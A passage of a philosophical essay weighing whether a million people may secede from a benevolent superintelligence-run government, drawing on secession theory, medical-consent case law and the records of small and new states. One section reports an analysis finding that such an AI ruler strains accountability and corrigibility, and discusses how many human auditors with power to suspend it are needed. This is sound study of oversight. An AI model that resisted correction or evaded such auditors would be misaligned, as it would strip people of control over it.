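"Just enough" could mean that the new government must protect rights to a fixed minimum level, or to a level that depends on how well the order left behind protects them. Norway would probably have passed either test in 1905, because Norwegian officials could protect people about as well as Swedish ones. The million could easily pass the fixed test and fail the comparative one, because a human government as good as any that exists today would meet most fixed standards but protect people far less well than the superintelligence does.

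### Both standards appear in Wellman's work

Wellman's usual wording suggests a fixed standard, which a government can meet without being as good as another one. His 2005 book gives the right to secede to groups that can "adequately perform" a state's functions, and *Liberalism, Self-Determination, and Secession* gives it to groups large enough to perform those functions "satisfactorily".

Yet Webb reports that, on page 79 of the same book, groups have no right to secede if they would create a less just or less democratic state. This comparative standard seems deliberate, because Lindsay and Wellman (2003) also use one in *Lincoln on Secession*, an article that shares its title with a chapter of the book. They limit the right to groups able and willing to form a state "at least as just" as the old one. Elsewhere in the article, they say a group may not secede to form a "substantially less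 just" state, which is a looser test that a slightly less just state would pass.

The rest of the article suggests what Lindsay and Wellman meant to compare. The injustice is slavery, which they think invalidated the South's claim. They treat a loss of prosperity differently. Lincoln warned that Southerners would be poorer outside the Union, and Lindsay and Wellman reply that Southerners were entitled to decide whether independence was worth being poorer. They point out that they could earn more as investment brokers, but nobody thinks they must therefore give up teaching. In a note they add that nobody has a right to the most efficient government possible. They do find it plausible that each person has a right to a "decent minimum", so that secession would be wrong if it pushed unwilling people into extreme hardship.

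The most natural reading combines the two standards. A new state must perform its functions to some fixed level, and its laws must treat people at least as justly as the old state's laws did. The million could meet both standards with fair courts and equal laws, even if their hospitals were much worse.

This reading works only if worse medical care doesn't make a state less just. Altman and Wellman include medical care among the rights that states must protect, so a government that lets people die whom the previous one would have saved seems to protect their rights less well, even if it treats all its citizens equally. A government that allows slavery is clearly unjust, but it is much harder to tell whether one that provides worse cancer care is unjust or only less effective.

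The Confederacy also shows that a comparison between two governments must specify when each is judged. Slavery was legal in the Union in 1861, and Lincoln said at his inauguration that he had no intention of interfering with it in the states where it existed. A Confederacy that kept the same people enslaved would have been no worse in that respect than the country it left. Lindsay and Wellman's verdict makes sense only if they are comparing the Confederacy with what the Union could become through military force. If the million had to match what the superintelligence could become, the standard they had to meet would rise every year.

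### People who happen to start inside the better order

Suppose human officials would govern two neighbouring regions equally well. One region has belonged to the AI-run order for fifty years, and the other has always been independent. Under a comparative standard for secession, the independent region may keep governing itself, but its neighbour may not secede and do the same.

Secession takes away existing protection, which matters a great deal to a woman halfway through a course of treatment. It matters less for a child born ten years later, who never had the protection and is in the same position as a child across the border.

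Under this standard, the right to secede also shrinks as the existing government improves. A region might qualify in the superintelligence's first year, when the superintelligence governs slightly better than people do, but not in its tenth, even though the region's own judges and doctors have become no less capable. *Liberalism, Self-Determination, and Secession* similarly objects that theories that justify a state purely by the peace it secures and the rights it protects block secessions that seem permissible.

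But a fixed standard also has a drawback. Webb asks whether a right to secede that rests on liberal principles should let a group set up a state where people have fewer rights than before. Allowing this would mean some people lose freedoms they now have, but few movements would qualify if it were forbidden, because many want independence to preserve a traditional way of life. A fixed standard protects some freedoms absolutely and leaves the rest to the new state, so the minimum it sets affects both which freedoms people could lose and how many movements qualify.

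### What the two standards would mean in deaths

Some invented figures show how large the disagreement could be. Suppose the million have 10,000 births a year, and the rates below describe life under the superintelligence and after leaving it.

| Assumed rate | With the superintelligence | After leaving | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Homicides per 100,000 people | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
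| Deaths from all causes per 1,000 people | 4 | 8 | 4,000 |

The bottom row assumes that AI medicine halves the death rate. It already includes the children and the homicide victims, so adding the three numbers would count those people twice.

The rates of child deaths and homicide after leaving are close to those of safe, rich countries that humans run today. A fixed standard set at that level would let the million leave, regardless of the last column. If preventable deaths count as injustice, the "at least as just" standard would not let them leave. That seems far too strict, because nine more homicides a year would alone be enough to keep a region of a million people under a government it rejects.

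The "substantially less just" standard requires a way to measure the difference, and the obvious measures conflict. Homicides rise tenfold, child deaths triple and total deaths only double. Someone comparing ratios would therefore worry more about nine murders than about 4,000 deaths, which would be the main concern for someone counting deaths.

The figure of 4,000 also needs care, because medicine only postpones deaths. In a population of constant size, a death rate of 4 per 1,000 would mean that people live 250 years on average. Unless the superintelligence can extend lives that far, the death rate under it will rise as the people it has saved grow old, and the gap will narrow.

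Years of life lost are a better measure. If each of the 4,000 would otherwise have lived another ten years, 40,000 years of life would be lost for every year of independence, an average of about two weeks for each of a million people. Plenty of people might give up two weeks a year to live under a government they believed in, but the whole loss in any one year would fall on the 4,000 who died.

### Why a fixed standard can still rise

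A fixed standard can come to require more than today's hospitals provide. In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that a right entitles people to social guarantees against "standard threats", meaning common and serious threats that people can do something about. A government violates people's right to life if it leaves them exposed to ordinary dangers that it could guard against, but not simply by failing to prevent every death.

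The principle stays the same, but the list of such dangers changes as technology lets people remedy more of them. In 1700 governments could do little about smallpox. By 1950 a vaccine was cheap and widely available, and a government that let the disease spread would have failed its people badly. Shue did not discuss superintelligence, but his idea extends to it easily. If a superintelligence could cure most cancers at little cost, cancer would become a standard threat, and a death rate of 8 per 1,000 might no longer be acceptable.

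Unlike a comparative standard, this one applies to every country, including those that never belonged to the AI-run order, so it doesn't penalise people for where they start. It also doesn't require a new state to match the superintelligence in everything. For example, the state wouldn't have to provide a treatment for a disease that affects three people in the region, because such a disease is not a standard threat.

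How high the standard rises depends on who must be able to remedy the threat. If only the new state's own doctors count, cancer remains as hard to treat as it is today, so the standard barely rises. If it is enough that someone somewhere can cure it, a fixed standard becomes almost as demanding as a comparative one for common diseases. A sensible middle position would be to count any remedy the new state could make, buy or let its people travel to get.

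*Secession and Political Capacity* supports counting help from outside, noting that no country makes all its own medicines. It imagines independence for the tiny Belgian and Dutch enclaves around the village of Baarle, and argues that they would have enough capacity because their residents could cross a border to go to school or see a doctor. By the same reasoning, the million could meet the raised standard with an open border and a budget for foreign medicine. The superintelligence could not close the border and then declare the region incapable, for the same reason that it could not bar everyone from training as a judge.

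This makes a refusal to use available cures much harder to defend than an inability to provide them. A group that barred its citizens from receiving AI treatment anywhere would fail the raised standard. A group at level 4, which buys AI services from outside, could easily meet it, but would grow more dependent on the superintelligence with each new cure.

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) contains a standard that rises in a similar way. It recognises everyone's right to "the highest attainable standard" of health. The United Nations committee that monitors the treaty explained in 2000 that what is attainable depends on a person's biology and a state's resources, so a country does not have to match the best one. *Secession and Political Capacity* likewise says it is too strong to claim that anything short of the best health care violates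 a human right.

The treaty also requires governments to improve over time, and the committee strongly presumes against deliberate steps backwards. A government that takes one must show that it has carefully considered every alternative. Giving up the superintelligence's medicine would be a very large step backwards. The new state could reply that it had no earlier record of its own to fall short of. But the committee for the covenant on civil and political rights holds that people keep that treaty's protection when their state breaks up. If the same approach applied to health, a new government would find it hard to claim that it was starting from nothing. So the million might have to show that they had looked for ways to keep the medicine, such as treatment across the border, before giving any of it up.

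### Adults who can refuse protection

A fixed standard sets what a government must offer, but adults may turn the offer down. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court inferred from its earlier decisions that competent adults have a constitutionally protected interest in refusing medical treatment.

Lindsay and Wellman end their discussion of Lincoln's arguments with the case of Dax Cowart, who was given medical treatment against his will. An explosion killed his father and left Cowart blind and severely burned. He decided that his life was not worth the agonising daily treatment, but the hospital staff continued it and took away his telephone so that he couldn't call a lawyer. Years later he was glad to be alive, but he still insisted that the staff had wronged him and that he would refuse again. Setting slavery aside, Lindsay and Wellman take a similar view of the South, because people can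 be wronged when others overrule their decision, even if everyone is later happy with the result.

The comparison with Cowart helps the million answer a superintelligence that correctly predicts they will be glad if it stops them from leaving. But Cowart was refusing treatment for himself, for injuries he already had, and he could have changed his mind at any time. Someone who votes to leave at thirty has not refused treatment for a cancer that appears at sixty, and a neighbour who voted to stay has not refused any treatment.

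Suppose the 4,000 extra deaths include 20 children, and the other 3,980 people are adults who voted in the same proportions as everyone else. About 2,390 of them would have voted to leave and about 1,590 to stay. Even if a vote to leave counted as a refusal of treatment, only the people who voted to leave would have refused. An open border is better for both groups, because each person can decide about treatment when they need it.

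Letting people decide individually works less well for policing, because if human detectives solve fewer murders, everyone in the region is less safe, however they voted. So although the nine extra homicides are far fewer than the deaths from illness, they are harder to justify by consent than many of those deaths.

### Children, who cannot

Children can't refuse protection on their own behalf, and their parents have only limited power to refuse it for them. Lindsay and Wellman quote Rousseau's remark that a person may give himself away but "cannot alienate his children". They use it to deny that the founders of the United States could bind later Southerners to the Union. By the same argument, parents can't commit their children for life, either to the superintelligence or to living without it.

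American courts have given parents more freedom over schooling than over medicine. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents keep their children out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until sixteen. The Amish were training their children for farm and household work, and nobody had shown that missing one or two years of high school would harm the children's health. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the three children had told the court what she wanted. He wrote that a child who hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with the Amish.

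*Yoder* gives the million a reasonable case for running schools worse than the superintelligence's, as long as the schools prepare children for adult life in the region. Douglas's objection suggests that the schools must also teach children enough to live in the remaining order if they choose to move there as adults.

Courts usually override parents' religious objections to medical treatment when a child's life is at stake. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about child labour, the Supreme Court said that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. In 1968 it upheld a ruling that let judges in Washington State order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses. An English court ordered transfusions in 1990 for a fifteen-year-old Witness with leukaemia. After he turned eighteen and could legally decide for himself, he refused them and died.

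But courts don't insist on every treatment that might help. In *Newmark v. Williams* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court declined to order chemotherapy for a three-year-old whose Christian Scientist parents objected. The treatment was dangerous and painful, and doctors gave it about a 40 per cent chance of success. A superintelligence's medicine would probably be much more like a transfusion than that chemotherapy. If it could cure a child's leukaemia safely in an afternoon, a court following these precedents would order the treatment.

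Each of these rulings concerns one child and one treatment, and none requires a community to remain under a government because that government has better hospitals. A child in the United States is nearly three times as likely to die before the age of five as a child in Japan, yet no court stops Japanese families from moving to the United States. If parents may lawfully accept that increase in risk, it is hard to treat a similar one, such as a rise in child deaths from 1 to 3 per 1,000 births, as an absolute bar to secession.

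The rulings support a strict duty on the new state. Its courts would need the power to send a sick child to the remaining order for treatment, even if the parents and most voters objected to AI medicine. That might prevent most of the 20 extra deaths, but it would not save a newborn who needs help within minutes. The state might therefore also have to allow AI equipment in its maternity wards. If the group refused both measures, some children would die because of a belief they were too young to hold.

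### How an AI-run order would score

A comparative standard also requires someone to judge the government the group is leaving. We have assumed that the superintelligence is benevolent and competent, but a government can be both and still lack features people expect of a just one. Rost assesses a possible governing role for a superintelligence on six dimensions and finds structural failures on four.

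| Dimension | The problem with a superintelligence | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can't assess reasons that their minds can't follow | New political theory |
| Non-domination | The gap in ability leaves people unable to contest its decisions effectively | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity, or leaving decisions to the lowest level that can handle them | Its better results keep creating grounds to widen its powers | Better institutions |
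| Resilience | If it fails, there may be nothing to take over | Better institutions |
| Accountability | Overseers can't properly judge its explanations or be sure that sanctions will work | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system able to resist | Technical progress |

The first four rows list the structural failures. Rost argues that some of these safeguards would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly and still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders. The legislature's check can work even when the bank's explanations are poor, because legislators and their economists understand enough to judge the bank's results. If nobody can independently evaluate a superintelligence, its decisions all become difficult to explain, question and contest.

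Rost examines an authority far more limited than the AI-run order: it has a narrow mandate, democratic human governments keep all other powers, and people must periodically renew its authority. An order in which a superintelligence performs the main functions of government would presumably do worse. A government of the million could probably do better on most of the six dimensions, since voters can follow a human minister's reasons and dismiss her if they disagree. But human governments can be secretive and corrupt, so it would have to govern openly and honestly to do better.

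This bears on the remark that Webb reports. The million's state would be more democratic than an unelected superintelligence, so it would meet the condition on democracy. But a state that is less just also fails the test, however democratic it is. The million would need to argue that rule without effective control is itself an injustice. That argument fits poorly with the view of Altman and Wellman, who deny that democracy is a human right.

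One might also object that Rost's result was inevitable. The six dimensions come largely from democratic and republican theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and control their rulers, so a ruler nobody can understand was bound to fail. Rost replies that the framework gives mixed results for existing institutions: central banks do fairly well on accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. These results show that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but they are weaker evidence that the same requirements should apply to a superintelligence. Rost accepts that some of the failures may reveal limits in political theory.

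More importantly for the million, none of the six dimensions measures how many people die. An order could fail four of them and still save 4,000 lives a year. Rost calls better results the strongest case for AI government, but thinks the case depends on people being able to compare them with a credible alternative. Deaths are easier to count than most results, and if the million left, their state would provide the alternative, a human-run society next door with a similar population. The people who stayed would then have better evidence of how much the superintelligence was helping them.

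### When leaving would harm the remaining order

The capacity condition also protects the people who stay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wellman would let a resource-rich region leave only if it shared what the remaining state needed to keep functioning. A superintelligence governing those who stayed would seldom need much from a region of a million people. Lindsay and Wellman think even a majority may break away from a minority, unless the minority would be too vulnerable to run a country alone. A superintelligence could provide good courts for a thousand people, so it would not matter much how few stayed.

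One exception would be a region that contains the power stations and data centres that the superintelligence runs on. If 40 per cent of its computing capacity were there, switching it off on independence day could close hospitals everywhere else. The million would have to keep the machines running until the remaining order had built replacements. Lindsay and Wellman similarly think the South's share of the national debt could have justified making secession gradual or provisional until the South paid, but not forbidding it.

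Human overseers would be harder to replace than data centres. Suppose 2,000 people have the training to audit the superintelligence's decisions and the authority to suspend it, and 1,200 of them leave with the million. This could easily happen, because people who worry about the power of AI have reason both to take such jobs and to leave. The courts and hospitals would work as well as before, so the remaining order would still pass a test based only on how well it protected people. But on Rost's account, a human institution must have both the authority to override the system and the practical ability to use it. The 800 who stayed might have the authority but be too few to use it.

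The remaining order could ask for time to train new auditors, and the departing ones could work across the border for a few years. Keeping them by force would be much harder to justify, since they could resign or emigrate even if nobody seceded. Lindsay and Wellman argue that Lincoln could not use Southerners merely as a means to preserve a model democracy for future generations, and forcing auditors to stay in the AI-run order for everyone else's safety looks similar. Yet Lindsay and Wellman also claim that the North would have had to stay in the Union if that had been the only way to end slavery, so they accept that a terrible injustice to others can override a group's right to leave. The people left with a benevolent superintelligence would face a risk rather than an existing injustice, which could justify delaying the secession more easily than refusing it.

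The superintelligence could not create such an obstacle by threatening to govern badly after the split, just as a government can't cancel a region's right to secede by threatening to attack it. *Secession and Political Capacity* makes the same point about a state that threatens to poison its own people's drinking water.

Departures that are harmless individually could also do damage together. Suppose that the AI-run order has 50 million people and needs 20,000 human overseers, and that one person in every thousand is able and willing to do the job. It then needs at least 20 million people. Thirty regions of a million people each could leave without causing a shortage, but the departure of a thirty-first would leave the order with too few overseers.

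Lincoln made a broader version of this objection, arguing that one secession sets a precedent for the next until nothing is left. Lindsay and Wellman answer that a government can forbid harmful secessions and permit harmless ones, just as the law forbids drunk driving but not driving in general. Wellman usually answers fears of endless division by saying that very small groups can't run states. That reply doesn't help here, because it limits how small the new states can be, not how many people leave.

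Forbidding only harmful secessions would protect the remaining order but be hard on the thirty-first region. Its people may be as eager to leave and as capable as those who left earlier, yet they would have to stay only because they voted last. It would be fairer to ask every region that leaves, starting with the million, to help pay for finding and training overseers among the people who stay.

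## What small and newly independent states show about human capacity

Every state before the 2020s governed without advanced AI, so people can run courts, hospitals and police forces by themselves. The best human governments would meet almost any fixed standard that doesn't require the superintelligence's medicine, but the worst would fail nearly all of them.

### How far apart human governments are

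Keeping young children alive takes vaccines, midwives, clean water and a government that can organise them, so child mortality is a fair test of a state. *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026) puts deaths before the age of five in 2024 at 115.6 per 1,000 births in Nigeria and 2.0 in Estonia. Estonia's figure matches the lowest rate for any country with at least 10,000 births a year.

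With 10,000 births a year among the million people, 20 young children would die annually at Estonia's rate and 1,156 at Nigeria's. In the earlier invented example, leaving the superintelligence for a good human government led to 20 more child deaths a year. The increase would be more than fifty times as large under one of the weakest governments.

In 2015, the members of the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, which call on every country to reduce child deaths to 25 or fewer per 1,000 births by 2030. Sharrow and colleagues report that 60 countries risk missing that target.

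Courts and policing vary just as much. The World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index (2025) scores 143 countries on such things as corruption, basic rights and how well the courts work, based on the experiences of more than 215,000 members of the public and over 4,100 responses from legal experts. Denmark scored highest, at 0.90 out of 1, and Venezuela lowest, at 0.26, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus moves up a place to 30th in world rule of law index* (2025).

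The world's homicide rate in 2024 was 5.1 per 100,000 people, according to United Nations figures quoted by Human Progress. Japan's is below 1. Jamaica's was 53.1 in 2022, according to World Bank data in Lumistats' *Homicide Rate by Country*. At Jamaica's rate, the one million people in the earlier example would have 531 murders a year instead of ten.

Denmark has been a state for about a thousand years and has six million people. The million would be founding a small state from nothing, so small states and new ones are a better guide to what might happen to them.

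### Whether a million people are too few

Running a state has fixed costs. Suppose a parliament, a central bank, a drug regulator and a few embassies cost $500 million a year regardless of population. A country of 50 million pays $10 per person, and a country of one million pays $500.

In *The Size of Nations* (2003), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore weigh this saving against the more varied demands that people in a large state make of a single government. Free trade favours small states because their firms can find customers abroad.

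In "Small States, Small Problems?" (2000), William Easterly and Aart Kraay tested whether small size harms a state by comparing states of fewer than a million people with larger ones. After accounting for region, they found that the small states had higher average incomes and grew about as fast. Their growth was more erratic, partly because they trade more and so suffer more when world prices move against them, but Easterly and Kraay found that the benefits of trade outweighed this.

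Iceland, Luxembourg and Malta each have well under a million people. Their child death rates in 2024 were 2.8, 2.2 and 5.3 per 1,000 births, all below the US rate of 6.5. The World Justice Project ranks Luxembourg 7th in the world for the rule of law.

Malta's record is more mixed. MaltaToday's *Malta slips one place in global rule of law rankings* ranks it 12th for order and security but only 43rd for limits on government power and 48th for civil justice. After a car bomb killed the investigative journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia in 2017, a public inquiry held the state responsible for creating a climate of impunity. In a small country, officials and the people meant to check them often know each other, which may make independent oversight harder.

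Cyprus is closest in size to the million, with roughly that many people in the area its government controls. It ranks 30th overall, but the Cyprus Mail reports that it ranks 112th for avoiding unreasonable delay in civil cases. A state can therefore meet a reasonable overall standard and still do poorly at something that matters a great deal to the people affected, such as settling debt cases promptly.

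Other small states do much worse. In the Comoros, 39 young children die per 1,000 births, and in Fiji the rate rose from 22.6 in 2000 to 29.1 in 2024. In 2022, the homicide rate was 41.2 per 100,000 people in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and 36.9 in Saint Lucia. According to Global Issues' *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (2023), organised crime accounts for half of all homicides in the Americas. Trafficking gangs that operate across the region may outmatch a small island's police force.

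A million people can evidently run a state well, though small states can also be run badly. Population size would be a weak reason for refusing to let a group that large secede.

### Five new states

Newly independent states also resemble the million because they had to take over functions that a larger state had performed or supervised. The table gives the share of votes cast for independence and the number of deaths before age five per 1,000 births. The mortality figures are from Sharrow and colleagues.

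| State | Year of independence | Vote to leave | Deaths in 1990 | Deaths in 2000 | Deaths in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 1991 | about 95% | 10.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Estonia | 1991 | 78% | 17.7 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Timor-Leste | 2002 | 78.5% | 228.0 | 111.5 | 47.6 |
| Montenegro | 2006 | 55.5% | 16.5 | 14.2 | 2.4 |
| South Sudan | 2011 | 98.8% | 301.3 | 180.1 | 96.7 |

Slovenia was the richest republic in Yugoslavia and already had its own parliament, ministries, courts and territorial defence force. Its war of independence lasted ten days and killed fewer than a hundred people. Afterwards, most officials kept their jobs.

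Estonia was independent between the world wars. As a Soviet republic it kept its own ministries and an old university, although Moscow controlled much of the economy. It introduced a new currency in 1992 and joined the European Union in 2004. Its child death rate is now well below Russia's 5.2, and Euronews (2025) lists it among the ten best countries in the world for the rule of law.

But competent officials did not protect everyone equally. Estonia gave citizenship automatically only to people who had been citizens before the Soviet annexation of 1940 and to their descendants, which left about a third of its residents, most of them Russian speakers, without it. A state formed by the million could likewise be well run and still treat the people who had voted to stay as outsiders.

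Timor-Leste lost most of its senior officials and many of its teachers after the 1999 vote for independence, because Indonesians had held those jobs and they left. Militias backed by the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people and destroyed most of the territory's buildings. The United Nations then governed the territory for two and a half years while it trained Timorese officials. Even so, fighting between parts of the new army and police brought foreign troops back in 2006.

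Timor-Leste's child death rate has more than halved since 2000, which is an achievement. But Indonesia's fell faster, from 51.4 to 17.7, so Timor-Leste has slipped further behind the country it left, and it still misses the international target of 25. Few people would conclude that it should have stayed under Indonesian rule, but that is partly because Indonesia had invaded it and ruled it brutally, and the million have no such grievance.

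Decades of war left South Sudan with few roads, schools or trained officials, and it then had six years of self-government before independence. Nearly all the government's income came from oil, which it could export only through Sudan. In 2012 the government shut down production in a dispute over pipeline fees. A power struggle between the country's leaders became a civil war in 2013, and researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine later estimated that the war had led to about 383,000 deaths.

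The estimate of 96.7 for child deaths is very uncertain, with a range from 24.9 to 283.2, so the child death rate may have fallen a great deal since independence or may have risen. A government will struggle to prevent child deaths if it can't count them.

Montenegro is the closest match to the million. It has about 620,000 people, and a narrow majority voted to leave its union with Serbia. It had largely governed itself for years before the vote, and it left peacefully. Its child mortality rate is now less than half of Serbia's.

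Of the five, South Sudan had the largest majority for independence and the worst outcome, while Montenegro had the smallest majority and one of the best outcomes. The share of people who want a state is very weak evidence of whether they can run one, so a large majority for leaving the superintelligence would not count towards meeting the capacity condition.

### What independence has cost

New states also tend to become poorer than they would have been if they had stayed. In *The economics of state fragmentation*, Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek (2022) estimate that income per head in countries that gained independence between 1940 and 2016 was about 24 per cent below that level, on average, in the tenth year after independence.

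Their method compares each new state with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mixture of countries that had not recently become independent. An earlier working paper, *The Economics of State Fragmentation* (Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek 2016), which they revised in 2018, sets out how it works. They choose the weights so that the mixture follows the new state's income as closely as possible in the years before independence and resembles it in such things as population, education, life expectancy and trade. The estimated effect *s* years after independence is then

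effect(*s*) = *y*(*s*) − Σ *wᵢyᵢ*(*s*)

where *y* is the logarithm of the new state's income per head, *yᵢ* is the same figure for country *i* in the mixture, and *wᵢ* is that country's weight. If a new state earns $7,600 a head and its twin earns $10,000, independence appears to have cost it 24 per cent.

A twin never matches its country perfectly. Armenia was already about 9 per cent poorer than its twin before it left the Soviet Union, so Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek subtract that gap from the later one. They also assign invented independence dates to countries that never seceded and run the same calculation. Any gap that appears for those countries must be an error in the method, so they subtract the average of those gaps too. After both corrections, Armenia still shows a loss in its early years of independence, but its long-run loss could be due to chance.

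The working paper's headline estimate is a loss of 23 per cent after thirty years, but with both corrections, about half of the new states lost income in the long run and 35 per cent gained. The evidence for a loss in the first decade is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a permanent one.

Even in the first decade, results differ widely across countries. The standard deviation in the published paper is 25 per cent, slightly more than the average loss. If the effects followed a bell curve, about one new state in six would have been richer after ten years than if it had stayed.

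In the working paper, former British colonies gained around 10 per cent in the medium run, while former Belgian colonies had lost half their potential income after thirty years. Czechoslovakia's peaceful division in 1993 had a modest and fairly brief cost. The break-up of the Soviet Union did the most damage at first. Part of that damage came from abandoning central planning. But when Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek compared the new states with five countries that had abandoned it without seceding, such as Poland and Hungary, they still attributed more than half of the loss to independence.

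They also examined what made the cost larger or smaller. Openness to trade was often the strongest predictor, and new states did better if they became more democratic and avoided war. There was no clear sign that holding a referendum made a difference. The working paper has some evidence that independence costs less in more populous states, which counts against Easterly and Kraay's optimistic view of small states. The published abstract puts more emphasis on geography: the losses fell mainly on landlocked countries that produce no oil.

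These findings fit the five cases fairly well. Slovenia, Estonia and Montenegro had working administrations before they left, had little or no fighting, and could trade with rich neighbours. Timor-Leste and South Sudan lacked trained officials and suffered serious violence. Sharrow and colleagues find the same pattern more widely. Children in fragile or war-torn countries are about three times as likely to die before age five as children elsewhere.

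Starting out poor is less of a handicap than the comparison suggests. North Macedonia, which also left Yugoslavia in 1991, had a child death rate of 36.5 in 1990, more than three times Slovenia's, but by 2024 the rate had fallen to 2.8. Peace and functioning institutions seem to matter more than a country's starting point.

Under our assumptions the million would have peace, but they may lack a working administration. Slovenia's judges kept working after independence, but a region that a superintelligence has governed may have no human judges, which would make it more like Timor-Leste in 1999.

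The 24 per cent figure measures the cost of a new border between places with roughly the same technology. The million would also give up the technology, which could easily cost them more than the border, so the figure is not a forecast of how much poorer they would become. But a loss of income alone need not breach a fixed standard. Estonia's economy shrank badly in the early 1990s, yet fewer of its children were dying by the end of the decade than at the start.

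### Whether a government must do everything itself

No state provides everything its people need, and some rely on others for functions that most governments regard as central. About twenty countries have no standing army. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and relies on its police and a mutual defence treaty with other American states. When rebels backed by Nicaragua's dictator invaded in 1955, the Organization of American States intervened and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. Iceland has a coast guard but no army, and depends on NATO.

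Some states even use a foreign court for final appeals. Several Caribbean countries send theirs to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, and Nauru sent some appeals to the High Court of Australia until 2018. The judges apply the law of the country where the case began, and that country can end the arrangement, as Barbados did in 2005 when it switched to a regional court.

Iceland relies on other countries for defence and Barbados sends final appeals to a court abroad, yet no one doubts that both are independent. The capacity condition can therefore require only that a government's work gets done under arrangements it can make and keep, even if others do some of that work.

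The most extensive example is the Compacts of Free Association. The United States administered the Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau after the Second World War. The first two entered compacts with it in 1986, and Palau did so in 1994. All three are members of the United Nations, make their own laws and conduct their own foreign policy. The United States defends them, keeps other countries' armed forces out, and provides money and services such as weather forecasting and mail. Their citizens may live and work in the United States without a visa.

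The islands give up some independence in return, because they must not do anything that the United States judges incompatible with its responsibility for their defence. They can end the compacts after a vote, although some of the defence arrangements would continue.

The islands share the United States' army and weather service, but not its standard of health care. Their child death rates in 2024 were between 21 and 27 per 1,000 births, more than three times the US rate, although estimates for such small populations are uncertain. Micronesia and Palau narrowly met the international target of 25, and the Marshall Islands narrowly missed it.

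Many islanders have used the open border to leave for good. The Marshall Islands' census counted 53,158 people in 2011 and 42,418 in 2021. If the border with the AI-run order were open, the nurses and teachers on whom the rest of the million relied could likewise leave.

Islanders can also lose access to a neighbour's services. In 1996 the US Congress passed a general welfare reform that made islanders living in the United States ineligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Congress restored their eligibility only in 2020. Congress had no dispute with the islands, but islanders who needed dialysis or cancer treatment had depended on a benefit that another country's legislature could remove.

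The Amish show that a community can limit technology for generations and still use outside help. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, and their local churches decide what members may own and use. Many are not allowed to own a car but can hire a driver, and they go to modern hospitals when seriously ill, often paying the bill with help from their church. The million could make the same distinction between owning a technology and using someone else's. They might keep advanced AI out of their own schools and offices but let a patient cross the border to a hospital that relies on it.

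The Amish have autonomy within the United States but are not independent of it, so their record is very weak evidence about running a state. American soldiers, police and courts protect them, and outside universities train their surgeons. Their exemptions from ordinary law also come from the federal government. Congress let them opt out of Social Security in 1965, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Yoder* let them end schooling early.

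### Buying warnings and emergency medicine from the superintelligence

Suppose the million secede and then buy storm and earthquake warnings from the superintelligence across the border. It predicts that a river will flood on Thursday, and a human official decides whether to evacuate the town. The group is independent in every sense that matters, just as the Marshall Islands are independent even though American forecasters help warn them of typhoons. The official may have no good reason to ignore the forecast, but that would also be true if it came from a reliable human forecaster.

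Emergency medicine is harder because it can involve deciding who lives. If a building collapses and injures 300 people when there are beds for 100, somebody has to decide who is treated first. An AI system that applied a rule passed by the region's parliament would be providing a service. If it also chose the rule, it would be making one of the gravest decisions a government makes, and the region's million people would still be partly governed by AI.

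The compacts also suggest limiting how broad a veto can be. A contract that let the superintelligence forbid anything it judged incompatible with public health would be far more intrusive than the American veto over defence, since almost any law affects somebody's health. The superintelligence could prohibit a dangerous sport or a badly designed road. It would again have the final say over much of the region's law, even if the contract were called a treaty.

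The purchased services should count towards the capacity condition, as treatment across a border does, but only if the protection lasts. Suppose training a surgeon takes twelve years and either side can end the contract with three years' notice. A region with no surgeons of its own could then go nine years without any.

The region could ask its supplier for twelve years' notice, which a benevolent supplier might well grant. Otherwise it would have to employ human surgeons whom most patients would rather avoid, and find a way to keep them in practice. Flood warnings need a smaller reserve, because a region that lost its forecasts could fall back on river gauges and sirens. More people would die in floods, but the state would still function.

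So the million could buy many services from the superintelligence and still count as self-governing, provided that humans set the rules and could keep basic services going if the contract ended. Barbados could leave its final appeals to judges in London and remain independent, but a highest court is the one function the million could not buy from the superintelligence without defeating their purpose, because they object to a machine deciding what their laws mean.

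### Where the human help came from

None of these states managed alone. Nearly half of Luxembourg's employees commute from France, Belgium and Germany, and many of its doctors trained in those countries. Most Icelandic doctors go abroad to specialise. Estonia had help from nearby Finland, and Timor-Leste had thousands of foreign administrators, police officers and doctors. Even the weakest states use vaccines developed by scientists elsewhere.

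If other human-run countries still existed, the region's million people could hire judges from them and send students to their universities, and the record of small states would be a reasonable guide. If the superintelligence governed everywhere else, there might be no working human surgeons to recruit. The region would also have to trade with an economy that could probably make most things better and more cheaply. It might still sell minerals, or things that people value because humans made them, but Luxembourg's success as a banking centre is weak evidence that those exports would pay for a health service.

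The sample also leaves out many of the places that would have done worst, because regions that everyone expects to fail rarely become independent. And it can show only that these states meet a fixed standard close to what human governments achieve now. If the standard rises to include curing every cancer that a superintelligence can cure cheaply, no state in history has met it.

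## Whether people governed by AI would still know how to govern

The people who run Iceland's hospitals and Estonia's courts learned from colleagues who already did the work. In a region that a superintelligence has governed for decades, there may be no such colleagues. The record of human states therefore shows what people can do with practice, and the million people who secede may be able to do far less on the day they leave.

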